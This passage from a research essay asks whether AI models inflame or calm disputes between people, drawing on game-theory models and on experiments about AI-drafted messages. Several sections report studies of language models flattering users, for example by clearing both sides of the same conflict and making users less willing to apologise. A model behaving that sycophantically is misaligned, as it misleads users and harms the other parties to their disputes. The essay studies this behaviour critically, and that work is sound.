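In the game above, an ordinary party wants to return friendliness. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better in any single round by being hostile, or defecting, whatever the other does. Cooperation can be worthwhile only if more rounds may follow. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

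*Tit-for-tat* is a strategy for the repeated game that starts with cooperation and then copies the opponent's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever if neither makes a mistake. But suppose that in round 1, player B mistakes A's cooperation for a defection.

| Round | A's move | B's move | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
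| 3 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |

The players keep taking turns retaliating, and each one's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5. Only another error can break the pattern. If the players mistake cooperation for defection as often as the reverse, they eventually spend equal time in all four combinations of moves, and the average is 2.25. Rarer errors delay this result without changing it. If the players only ever mistake cooperation for defection, they end up defecting permanently, with a payoff of 1 each, because no error of that kind can restore cooperation.

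A single misread message does more damage when the two sides take turns, as they usually do. Each message copies the tone of the one before it, so every message after the misread one is hostile. The hostility neither grows nor fades, which corresponds to a loop gain of exactly 1.

An assistant could change the error rate, which matters a great deal in a short dispute. If a reader misreads 2% of messages, the chance of at least one error in ten messages is 18%. At 5% it is 40%, and at 10% it is 65%. Whether the two sides' errors are linked also matters. If both players misread each other in the same round, they skip the alternating retaliation and go straight to mutual defection. When errors run in both directions and always coincide, the long-run average payoff drops from 2.25 to 2. Two copies of the same AI model might share errors in this way, but experiments are needed to find out how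 often.

### Forgiveness, contrition and Pavlov

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity, contrition and a strategy called Pavlov as remedies for errors.

*Generous tit-for-tat* returns cooperation for cooperation but lets some defections pass. Let q be the probability that it forgives one. If q is too high, an opponent can profit by defecting. A single defection earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round the opponent goes back to cooperating and meets retaliation with probability 1 − q, which means getting 0 instead of 3. The defection doesn't pay if:

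3(1 − q) ≥ 2

q ≤ 1/3

If a generous player forgives a fraction q of defections, an opponent who always defects gets 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4q. That is no better than steady cooperation if q is at most one half. The stricter limit of one third applies, so a generous player can forgive one defection in three without making exploitation profitable.

Between two such players, each retaliation provokes another with probability two thirds, so a misread move leads to two retaliations on average instead of an endless series. If both players misread 5% of cooperative moves and never mistake a defection for cooperation, strict reciprocity eventually earns them 1 each per round, while generosity earns them about 2.9.

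A *contrite* player who has defected by mistake accepts the opponent's retaliation and keeps cooperating. Wu and Axelrod found that generosity was highly effective against players who had not adapted to errors. Contrition was even better at restoring cooperation quickly among players who had. But they studied errors in carrying out a choice, which the person responsible can notice. If B misreads A's friendly move, A has nothing to regret and sees B's retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

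*Pavlov* changes its move whenever the last payoff was low. After B's misreading, B defects and A gets 0, so A defects as well. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperating after two bad rounds. Neither side needs to know who made the mistake. However, against an opponent who always defects, Pavlov cooperates every other round and gets 0 in those rounds.

The difference between a slip and a misreading suggests that it matters how much a user delegates. A user who approves a draft can notice that it is harsher than intended and, if it goes out anyway, can understand the angry reply. A user whose assistant sends messages without approval may never have seen the message, and so has no reason for contrition. Generosity requires less information, because the forgiving party doesn't need to know whether the offence was real. Whether an assistant should forgive on its user's behalf is a separate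 question about whose interests it serves.

### Why a conflict can end without a peacemaker

Unlike tit-for-tat players, the players in *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) consider what hostility reveals about their opponent, and the same reasoning that starts a conflict eventually ends it. Two groups meet repeatedly, with a new generation taking over at each step. Each generation learns only how the other group's last act appeared. A friendly act looks hostile with probability e, but a hostile act never looks friendly.

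Suppose each group begins with a 30% suspicion that the other is a committed aggressor, the error rate is 5%, and a friendly act is worthwhile as long as suspicion is below 0.47, as in the example above. The first friendly act happens to look hostile. By Bayes' rule, the reader's suspicion rises to:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.90

The reader therefore turns hostile. The other side's assistant then receives a message that really is hostile, can't tell whether the hostility is a reaction to an earlier error, and turns hostile too.

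Time weakens this evidence. By step t there have been t chances for an error to start a conflict, so the suspicion of someone who sees hostility is:

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − (1 − e)^t))

As t grows, the suspicion falls back towards p, which is 30% here. By then most pairs of ordinary groups would have entered conflict by accident anyway, so being in conflict is hardly any evidence about the other side. At step 13 the suspicion falls below 47%, and an ordinary group tries a friendly act whatever it has just seen. If the other group is also ordinary, peace returns until the next error.

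The table applies the model to two ordinary groups, with L at 1.

| Initial suspicion | Error rate | Steps between fresh starts | Share of time in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 13 | 29% |
| 30% | 1% | 58 | 25% |
| 10% | 5% | 3 | 10% |

Cutting errors by four fifths hardly reduces the share of time spent in conflict, and even as the error rate approaches zero, that share falls only to about 23%. This is because a hostile act is strong evidence of aggression when errors are rare, so trust takes longer to return. Reducing the initial suspicion helps far more. If the same holds for disputes between people, an assistant that reads messages more accurately but leaves its user just as suspicious would prevent some quarrels but make others last longer.

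Acemoglu and Wolitzky illustrate the cycles with Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought several civil wars between 1851 and 1902. Fighting resumed in the 1940s, and in 1957 some of the most hard-line leaders took the lead in making a power-sharing agreement that ended it. The example fits the model but doesn't test it, since wars can stop for many other reasons. Conflicts in the model still end if its assumptions are changed so that groups remember a fixed number of past acts, or so that they don't know how many steps have passed.

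A group that learned it had started the conflict would stop fighting at once, because it could no longer infer anything about the other side's character from that side's hostility. Leaders are more likely to keep fighting when they feel sure the other side started it than when they are in doubt. An assistant that confidently told its user "they started this" could therefore prolong a quarrel that the user's doubt would have ended.

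An assistant could also change how much a message's tone reveals. In the model, a friendly act proves that the sender is not an aggressor. Suppose instead that, after AI polishing, 80% of aggressors' messages and 95% of ordinary people's look friendly. If a reader initially sees a 30% chance that the sender is an aggressor, a friendly message lowers it only to about 27%, and a hostile one raises it to 63% instead of 90%. With these invented figures, polishing makes a hostile message less alarming but a friendly one much less reassuring. Readers might then look for evidence that an assistant can't supply as easily, such as a refund.

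### Whether the sender knows about the misreading

The generations in *Cycles of Conflict* have almost no memory, but the 2024 chapter by Acemoglu and Wolitzky shows that a better record of events isn't enough to solve the problem. It compares two pairs of parties who remember everything they have seen. In one pair, both parties know how each act came across, while in the other, only the party reading the act knows.

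Two ordinary parties eventually reach lasting peace with probability 1 if both know how each act was read. When B mistakes a friendly act for a hostile one, A can see the mistake and understands why B's reply is hostile. A stays friendly until B reads an act correctly and learns that A is not an aggressor.

If only the reader knows how it read a message, an error at the very beginning can leave both sides hostile permanently. With the same 30% suspicion and 5% error rate, B's misreading raises its suspicion of A to 90%, and B turns hostile. A then considers whether B is an aggressor, B misread A's last act, or A is misreading B's. A's suspicion rises to 81%, well above the limit, so A becomes hostile too and confirms B's fear. From then on, neither learns anything new, because ordinary parties and aggressors now behave alike. Each side has a complete record, but the records disagree about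 who started it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote the historian Richard English on Northern Ireland: "Everyone claims to be reacting appropriately to someone else's violence."

Kydd expected tragic spirals between security seekers to make up a small proportion of conflicts, especially as information improved. Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept this for a single encounter but not for a long relationship, in which rare errors can do lasting damage.

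Two people with separate assistants are normally like the second pair, because neither sees how the other's assistant interpreted a message. If both people used the same AI model, the buyer could ask it how a draft was likely to come across, and the answer might be close to how the seller's assistant would interpret it. Shared errors make things worse for two tit-for-tat players, but they would be useful here because the buyer could anticipate them. The preview would be imperfect because the seller's assistant has also heard the seller's side of the story.

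### When talking first helps, and when it inflames

If the two sides can talk before they act, they might clear up the doubt. Economists call such talk *cheap* when it costs nothing and binds nobody, so either side could be lying. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) models two countries that decide at the same moment whether to arm. Each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's. Nearly all types of country would prefer that neither side armed, but will arm if they expect the other to. A few will arm whatever the other does.

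Those few can be enough to start an arms race. Suppose countries' costs of arming are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being the only unarmed side brings a loss of 1.2, and being the only armed side brings a gain of 0.05. The 5% of countries with a cost below 0.05 will always arm. This makes staying unarmed too risky for countries with a cost of up to 0.11, so they arm too. The risk then grows, which raises the cutoff to 0.17 and then 0.25, and after nine steps of this reasoning every country arms.

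Cheap talk can stop this chain if the messages separate different kinds of country. Before deciding, each side calls itself a hawk or a dove:

- Countries with a very low cost of arming call themselves doves and arm anyway, in the hope that the other side won't.
- Those with a slightly higher cost call themselves hawks. They mainly want to know what the other side will do, and the label settles it. Two hawks both stay unarmed, while a hawk and a dove both arm.
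- The rest, who are the large majority if committed aggressors are rare, call themselves doves and stay unarmed when they meet another dove.

Because the hawks have identified themselves, two doves have less reason to fear each other, which breaks the chain of mutual fear. If the countries that always arm are rare enough, the probability of an arms race can fall from 1 to nearly zero. This isn't guaranteed, since both sides might also ignore the messages. Baliga and Sjöström add that cheap talk can't solve the problem when it comes from a false alarm rather than doubt about the other side's preferences.

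An assistant that softened every message could undo this benefit. If it changed every "hawk" to "dove", everyone would again send the same message, readers would learn nothing from it, and the two sides would do no better than without talk. This is an inference from an unusual equilibrium, and real people don't divide so neatly into hawks and doves. Still, it suggests that blunt statements of what a party will do are sometimes worth keeping in a draft.

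A third party can also use talk to make matters worse. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) adds an "extremist" who knows what one side, A, is really like and sends a message that both sides can see. An extremist who wants A to fight, called a provocateur, provokes the other side, B, when A would otherwise stay peaceful but would fight out of fear. B turns hostile, and A does too. When the provocateur stays silent, B concludes that A isn't so easily frightened and becomes more hostile than if there were no provocateur. Every type of A and B would be better off without the provocateur.

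These results assume that hostility on one side encourages it on the other. If hostility makes the other side back down instead, a provocateur has no influence, but a pacifist does. In that case, a peace rally in A's country makes A more peaceful and B more aggressive.

Private advice from an assistant doesn't fit this model, because the provocation works only if both sides know about it. A chatbot's verdict that one partner forwards to the other fits better. The recipient may prepare for a fight because they expect the sender to act on the verdict, even if the sender didn't take it seriously. The similarity is only in the message's effect, since an ordinary assistant, unlike the provocateur, has no wish for conflict.

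### People who tried to return equal force

In the models so far, one side misreads the other, but people can also misjudge their own actions. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) tested this with six pairs of people. Each participant rested a left index finger under a small lever. A motor first pressed one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. The two then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds at a time. The experimenters told each person to use the same force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions.

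The force rose in every pair, by an average of 38% per turn and by 3.2 newtons over eight turns. In the terms used for messages, the 38% rise is a reactivity of 1.38 and a loop gain of about 1.9. To keep the force constant, each person would have had to aim for about 72% of the force they felt.

To find out why, Shergill and colleagues had another 12 people match a force applied to their own finger. Participants pressed too hard when they used their other hand directly, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick that controlled the motor. The brain seems to predict the sensation a person's own movement will cause and reduce it, so a self-made force feels about half as strong as the same force from outside. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* describes the same contrast between direct touch and a joystick or slider.

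In this experiment, both sides could honestly say that the other had pressed harder. The results do not imply that people also underestimate the harshness of what they write, or that an assistant might act like the joystick by putting some distance between the writer and the words. The mechanism concerns touch, and reading a sentence does not involve predicting the pressure of one's own finger. An AI drafter that tried to match the tone of an incoming message would not have this bodily bias, but it could have a different one. Researchers could measure that bias by asking the drafter to return equal hostility over several turns.

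### Runaway, cycles and recovery

In these examples, hostility grows stronger with each turn only in the force-matching experiment. Most of the models have only a friendly and a hostile option, so the closest they get to runaway escalation is hostility that never ends. That happens when a sender can't find out about an early misreading, when strict reciprocators make errors only in the hostile direction, and when fear spreads through an arms race without informative talk.

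Conflict comes and goes between tit-for-tat players if they can misread friendly acts as hostile and hostile acts as friendly. It also comes and goes if the parties' memory is so short that hostility eventually stops being evidence of the other side's intentions. Reciprocators who forgive are predicted to recover, as are ordinary parties who know how their acts came across. Parties who exchange credible signals are also predicted to recover in most cases, provided aggressors are rare.

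Even where the models predict recovery, it may come too late for a particular dispute. In the worked example of the conflict cycle, ordinary parties wait 13 steps between fresh starts, while the disputes in KODIS averaged 10.7 messages. A buyer and seller could walk away before either had reason to suspect the quarrel began with a mistake.

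## The case that loyal assistants inflame disputes

When two people misread each other, a small change in what one believes about the other can decide whether the quarrel ends. The case against user-loyal assistants is that they make each side think worse of the other. An assistant gets only one party's account, and its training rewards answers that party likes. People in a quarrel like to be told they are right. So the buyer of the jersey comes away convinced that the listing was misleading, and the seller comes away convinced that the buyer wants to undo a final sale. Both offer less and apologise less readily. Each takes the other's new stubbornness as proof of bad faith and reports it to their assistant, which agrees with that complaint too.

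On this view, an assistant can inflame a dispute even with polite drafts through *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to affirm its user more than the facts warrant. In the message-by-message illustration, sycophancy could raise both a user's reactivity and the standing grievance.

A second sycophantic assistant would at least double the effect. Suppose that an assistant raises its user's reactivity by 10%, which is again an invented number. For the pair with a reactivity of 0.9 and a grievance of 1 each, the tenth message then has a hostility of 6.5 with no assistants, about 8 with one and 9.6 with two. If the quarrel goes on, the gap widens until hostility settles at 10 with no assistants, about 18 with one and 100 with two.

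### One dispute, two users in the right

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would side with both parties to a conflict by giving them a version from each side. The conflicts came from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were at fault. GPT-4o took 1,591 posts whose writers had been judged not at fault and rewrote each one from the other person's point of view. Eleven models then judged the two versions separately, and had to answer either that the narrator was at fault or that the narrator was not.

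On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 68% for a small Llama model. The models were permitted only two answers and could not say "nobody was at fault", which might have been a sensible answer for some pairs.

The rewriting causes another problem. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. A model may therefore find the second narrator not at fault because the rewritten story leaves out what that narrator did. These omissions make the test a weaker measure of flattery but more like a real dispute, in which each side also leaves out awkward facts. An assistant can leave both users feeling vindicated either by flattering them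 or by believing their incomplete accounts.

Flattery seems to be part of the explanation. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) kept the facts the same and swapped only which party was "me" and which was "them". GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model still largely favoured the user. In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of romantic advice from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, most sycophancy scores changed little when the other partner told the story, although human raters saw larger differences in some answers.

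*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports the most recent measurements. In May 2026, Klem and Peters ran the two-sided test on 1,000 pairs, through both the consumer apps and the programming interfaces for developers. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry with a mother who went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the flipped version the mother asks about her much-needed night out with colleagues. The table shows how often each model cleared both sides.

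| Model | Consumer app | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

Most research on sycophancy uses the developer interface, so it may understate the sycophancy that ordinary users of three of these models encounter and overstate it for DeepSeek. Klem and Peters suspect that companies instruct their apps to be warm and supportive, but their study design could not identify the cause. The figures also go out of date quickly, since OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default while the two were still collecting data.

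Even the highest rate in the apps is below half, so in most of these conflicts, at least one of two people using the same app would have heard that they were at fault. Saying that both assistants always agree with their users is therefore an exaggeration. But an ordinary conversation is less blunt than a forced verdict. When the models in *ELEPHANT* wrote freely, they accepted the framing of both narrators in 76% of the pairs. GPT-4o judged these responses, and when Klem and Peters checked similar ratings against human annotators, GPT-4o found accepted framings much more often than the humans did.

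Training is a plausible source of the bias. Companies train models on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that, in pairs answering requests for advice, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The difference is small, but it recurs across many training examples.

The same habit appears in legal advice, where it is harder to notice. *DLawBench* (2026) tested models by having them interview a client and then write a memo. It found that they can base their analysis on the client's unverified story and use real legal knowledge to support it. If two companies each received such a memo, both could enter a contract dispute with a well-argued case based on facts the other side denies.

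### What affirmation does to the user

These tests show what assistants write, but an assistant's verdict affects a dispute only if it changes what the user does. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). Their 2025 preprint of the same title reported two of the experiments.

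In the first experiment, 804 people each imagined being the author of one of four Reddit posts. The forum's readers had found all four authors in the wrong, but GPT-4o had cleared them. Some participants read GPT-4o's approving reply, while others read a version that told them they were in the wrong. Everyone then wrote a message to the other person and rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The repair score combined ratings of whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves.

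The second experiment used the same disputes with 801 new participants, some of whom were told that the reply came from a person. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as one about excluding somebody or interfering in someone else's business. They discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

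| Experiment | Belief in being right, with approval | Willingness to repair, with approval |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical dispute | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Hypothetical dispute, human or AI adviser | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effect was smallest in the live chat, where approval lowered willingness to repair by about half a point on the seven-point scale. The live chat is the more realistic setting, and people presumably have firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. Still, one short conversation changed how people felt about a conflict they had lived through.

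In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants whose adviser had criticised them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose adviser had approved. In a quarrel like the one over the jersey, where the seller wants an apology, a drop of this size in the chance of getting one could prevent a settlement even if neither side wrote anything hostile.

The approving replies may have had this effect because they mentioned the other person less often and discussed that person's perspective less. The experiments didn't vary this separately, so the explanation remains a guess. It does fit the assistant's position, since the assistant knows the other person only through the user's account.

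Participants rated approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model that wrote them 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to consult it again. Participants in both groups described their AI as objective about equally often, according to the preprint. In the second experiment, people who thought their adviser was objective reacted more strongly to its approval. Together, these findings are worrying if many users see a chatbot as a neutral third party, as most of Wan and Hwang's interviewees did.

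### Approval compared with what?

All three experiments compared an AI that approved of the user with one that disapproved. None included a neutral AI or a group that used no AI. The 28% drop might therefore mean that approval makes people stubborn, that criticism makes them contrite, or both. Cheng, Lee and colleagues left out a neutral version partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Their approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did at the time, so it was a fair stand-in for them. But the experiments can't show whether consulting such a product makes people less conciliatory than consulting nothing.

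A later set of studies, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral AI, and its results are less alarming. In one experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with a sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than discussing it with a neutral AI did.

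This is awkward for the inflammatory view, which relies on each side coming to think worse of the other. Both sets of results can be true, because the studies measured different things. A user might become less willing to apologise without thinking any worse of the opponent. Sycophancy would then make disputes harder to settle mainly by reducing concessions, and less by making each new message look hostile. The neutral AI in these studies also differed from ordinary products. Ibrahim and colleagues added a second step to remove validating language from its answers, because the unmodified model tended to affirm users.

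The main experiment lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. They had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, except for a control group, which had none. People with the sycophantic AI reported less satisfaction with their real social contacts than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. The reason seems to be that they compared other people with the AI. The neutral group felt better understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13.

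In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic AI expected that a friend, relative or partner would take more effort to understand them. This suggests that assistants could also harm a couple in conflict more slowly, by making a partner who argues back seem like hard work compared with a chatbot that doesn't. But the effects were small, and the satisfaction question was exploratory and concerned social life in general. The expectation of extra effort was also weaker when the person was a romantic partner.

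### What separating couples describe

Experiments with strangers in short sessions could miss what happens in a marriage over months. For *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, a 2025 article on the news site Futurism, Harrison Dupré interviewed more than a dozen people who blamed chatbots for the end of a long relationship. She also reviewed chat logs, recordings and court records.

One husband said that arguments he and his wife had settled years earlier came back after she began discussing their marriage with ChatGPT at length. He described a "feedback loop" in which she responded to the chatbot's answers and became more and more upset, and the marriage collapsed in about four weeks. In a recording from another couple's car, the driver asks ChatGPT to judge her wife as if "a million therapists" were weighing in. Her wife has asked not to fight in front of their children, who are in the back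 seat, and the chatbot calls this "avoidance through boundaries".

Another woman received "pages and pages" of ChatGPT's text from her husband, all of it rebutting things she had said. She told him to stop and to give his views in his own words. Her complaint was partly about volume, since nobody can answer a partner who instantly produces 30 pages. The experiments on sycophancy measure how right the user feels, so they don't show how much the other person has to read.

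These stories are vivid, but they can't show how often chatbots inflame disputes. Harrison Dupré looked for people who blamed a chatbot for the end of their relationship, so her search excluded couples whom a chatbot had helped. Most of the accounts come from the partner who wasn't using the chatbot. People also seek advice when a marriage is failing, so the heavy use may have been a symptom of the breakdown. She acknowledges that some of the relationships may have been bad and that the advice to leave may have been sound. Several people said their spouses had accused them of abuse after long sessions with ChatGPT. They deny the abuse, and an outsider can't tell whether ChatGPT led the spouse to a false belief or helped them recognise real abuse.

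In these accounts, only one spouse has an assistant. Some of the distress comes from that imbalance, as when people felt that their spouse and the chatbot had "ganged up" on them. If both spouses had assistants, the imbalance might disappear, but the volume of text might double.

### Friends take sides too

People complained about each other to sympathetic listeners long before chatbots existed. Friends also hear one side, and people want their support. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they would look for in a conversation about a personal problem, those thinking of a close friend or relative rated care and validation as much more important than did those thinking of an AI. Approval from a person may be just as harmful. In the second experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the approving reply had the same effect on participants whether they thought a human or an AI had written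 it.

If the jersey buyer would otherwise have called a loyal sister, the sister's sympathy is already part of the buyer's reactivity. The assistant then makes the dispute worse only if it is more one-sided than the sister, or if the buyer consults it more often or believes it more readily.

There are reasons to expect all three. Cheng, Yu and colleagues point out that a friend may consider everyone the advice affects, and has to live with the consequences in a shared community. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, add that people often flatter each other in front of others who can ridicule the flattery, while normally only the user sees a chatbot's affirmation. A chatbot is also available at any hour. Users may discount a friend's support as loyalty but take the same words from a chatbot as impartial.

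The evidence for the first reason is weaker than it looks. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and professional advice columnists, who owed the users no loyalty. A fair test would compare chatbots with the people users actually confide in. The studies give one hint that chatbots might replace those people. After talking to a sycophantic AI, participants in the 592-person experiment felt more strongly that they had discussed their problem enough. Some of them may have skipped a conversation with a friend who would have disagreed.

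### From a surer user to a harsher dispute

An assistant's approval inflames a dispute only if it changes the message the user sends and that message provokes the other side. The experiments partly cover the first step but don't cover the second. Participants wrote messages about imaginary disputes, and nobody received them. Most of the other results are ratings people gave minutes after reading or chatting. A 10% drop in willingness to repair can't be converted into a reactivity, so the illustration with a 10% increase only shows how the harm could accumulate.

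A user who feels surer of being right may write a firmer message without writing a more hostile one, and there is evidence that AI-drafted messages are politer. The recipient may also not be very upset by the message. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the *Financial Times* that a girlfriend had broken up with him by giving him ChatGPT's explanation of how badly he had behaved. Harrison Dupré reports that this didn't upset him much because he didn't think he had been "a rat". The woman who received pages of rebuttal reacted very differently, and no experiment here shows which response is more common.

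Users are also sometimes right to feel sure of their position. The experiments with hypothetical scenarios used only disputes in which readers had judged the user to be in the wrong. A tenant whose landlord is withholding a deposit may need encouragement to keep asking for it. If one party is clearly at fault and both use sycophantic assistants, one assistant misleads the party at fault, but the other correctly tells the wronged party that they are right. The dispute may last longer than if the wronged party had given up, but few people would consider giving up a better outcome.

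The large differences between models suggest that an assistant can serve one user without being sycophantic, and that two people with less sycophantic assistants would face less of this risk. But users may not choose those assistants. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, and 55% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one, which they said understood them best. Someone who dislikes one assistant's verdict on a quarrel can also paste the same story into another.

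## The case that assistants calm disputes

An assistant can make its user's message to the other side kinder, even if its flattery also makes the user more certain of being right. Suppose the jersey buyer has just read "Now you are lying." The buyer could send an angry reply within seconds, but explaining the dispute to an assistant first takes time and may cool some of the anger. The assistant can point out that the seller may honestly believe the listing named no player. It can also remove the word "fraud" from the reply, restate the seller's point before disagreeing with it, and add an apology for the bad review, which the buyer would not have offered alone.

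In the message-by-message illustration, the pause gives the buyer's own reactivity time to fall. The charitable explanation lowers the interpretation factor, the gentler wording lowers the drafting factor, and the apology reduces the seller's grievance. If the seller's assistant does the same, the effects multiply. For the pair with a reactivity of 0.9 and a grievance of 1 each, cutting one party's reactivity by 10% lowers the resting level of hostility from 10 to about 7, and cutting both by 10% lowers it to about 5.3.

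By the same arithmetic, a 10% rise on both sides would take that pair to 100, so average hostility would go up if assistants calmed half of such pairs and inflamed the other half by the same percentage. For this view to hold, assistants must help often and rarely inflame disputes between people who are already close to a runaway quarrel.

### Suggested replies and rewrites before 2025

Research on this question began with tools much weaker than today's. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, studied "smart replies", short answers that a messaging app suggests and the user can send with one tap. In their first experiment, 219 pairs of online workters chatted about a policy issue for about seven minutes. Each person was separately assigned at random to chat with or without suggestions from Google's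 reply system. Suggested replies made up 14% of the messages people sent.

When a partner used more suggested replies, people rated that partner as more cooperative, felt closer to them, and wrote more positively themselves, even in messages they typed without help. People who like their partner might use more suggestions, so Hohenstein and colleagues based these estimates on who was randomly given the tool, not on who chose to use it.

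The change in typed messages matters most for a dispute because it means one side's AI-suggested warmth can change how the other side writes. The second experiment gives less support for this effect. In each of 291 pairs, both people received Google's suggestions, only positive suggestions, only negative suggestions, or no suggestions. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive ones or Google's did, but Google's did not make conversations significantly more positive than no suggestions did. When Hohenstein and colleagues excluded the suggested messages from the analysis, the differences between the groups almost disappeared. This suggests that the tool changed the tone of conversations mainly through the text it supplied.

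Suggested replies sped up conversation, and people who had them sent about 10% more messages a minute. The argument that assistants slow people down applies much less to a user who taps a ready-made answer than to one who stops to describe a quarrel.

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, studied something closer to a real disagreement. In October 2022 they recruited 1,574 people to chat about American gun policy and paired each with someone who disagreed. In some pairs, one person had an assistant built on the language model GPT-3. It intercepted that person's first message of more than four words, then one message every other turn, and offered three rewrites each time. One kind restated the partner's point, another acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and a third was simply more polite. The user could send a rewrite, edit it or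 keep the original.

Users accepted two thirds of the suggestions. Their partners, who had no assistant, reported feeling more understood and respected. Both sides became more willing to let political opponents express and argue for their views. An analysis of the messages found that the rewrites changed their tone but not their topics. Participants' positions on guns did not shift measurably.

The recipient therefore benefited most, which is encouraging for disputes in which only one side has an assistant. However, only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to the planned length, and they were strangers arguing about gun laws for a dozen messages, with no practical matter such as a refund to settle.

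### Whether a softer message gets a softer answer

An assistant that removes insults can calm a dispute only if people respond to the tone of the messages they receive. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, tested this with 3,303 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant wrote a political position and the reasons for it. A language model then produced a counterargument that was randomly assigned to be respectful or disrespectful, to appeal to evidence or emotion, to signal openness to compromise or not, and to mention a party or not. Participants then wrote a reply.

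Replies largely resembled the counterarguments they answered. Disrespectful counterarguments drew more disrespectful replies, and those open to compromise drew more replies that were also open to it. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues counted a reply as high-quality if it was respectful, avoided partisan attacks, and either gave a proper justification or showed willingness to compromise. A respectful tone in the counterargument raised the share of such replies by nine percentage points. Combining respect, evidence, openness to compromise and no mention of party raised the share from an estimated 24% to 47%.

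Signs of compromise also made replies less disrespectful, and an exploratory analysis found that evidence and openness to compromise worked about as well in a rude message as in a polite one. If the same is true of private disputes, an assistant that deletes an insult but also loses the offer next to it may leave the dispute more heated than if it had changed nothing. In the jersey quarrel, the seller's offer of $50 and the proposal to drop both reviews might do more to calm the dispute than any rewording.

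The next experiments show that users will follow advice to sound either friendlier or more assertive. Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg (2026), in *AI-Based Writing Assistants for Emotional Tone*, asked 1,532 people in Britain to imagine bargaining with a bicycle repair shop over price, warranty and delivery time. Each wrote one sentence to the shop, which a classifier trained for the study labelled as positive, negative or neutral. The assistant then advised people with negative messages to sound friendly to make a good impression, and people with positive messages to sound assertive to get a better offer. Neutral messages received one recommendation or the other. A comparison group received the same two recommendations at random.

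About 57% of people changed their message when the classifier had chosen the advice, compared with 38% when it was chosen at random. Hagedorn and colleagues had expected people to prefer the friendly advice, but the first experiment showed no reliable difference, and in the second more people acted on advice to be assertive (53%) than on advice to be friendly (45%). So an assistant's calming effect depends on which suggestions it makes, because users can't be relied on to reject harsh ones.

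In a third experiment, 408 other people read the messages from the shop's point of view, without knowing about the AI. On nine-point scales, the friendlier revisions raised how much they expected to enjoy working with the customer from about 3.8 to 4.6. The more assertive revisions lowered their willingness to make concessions from 5.2 to 4.7 when the classifier had chosen the advice, and to 4.2 when the advice was random. This contradicts the older finding that anger wins concessions in negotiations. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest that readers may have found the harsher tone inappropriate or insincere.

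At least in this case, the message that sounded less hostile also served the user's interests better, which matters for an assistant that owes its user a good result. But the main analysis did not test whether the *friendlier* revisions won larger concessions than the originals. The data are also from 2023, and the negotiation was imaginary and lasted one sentence. A customer who has just lost money to a repair shop might take advice less calmly.

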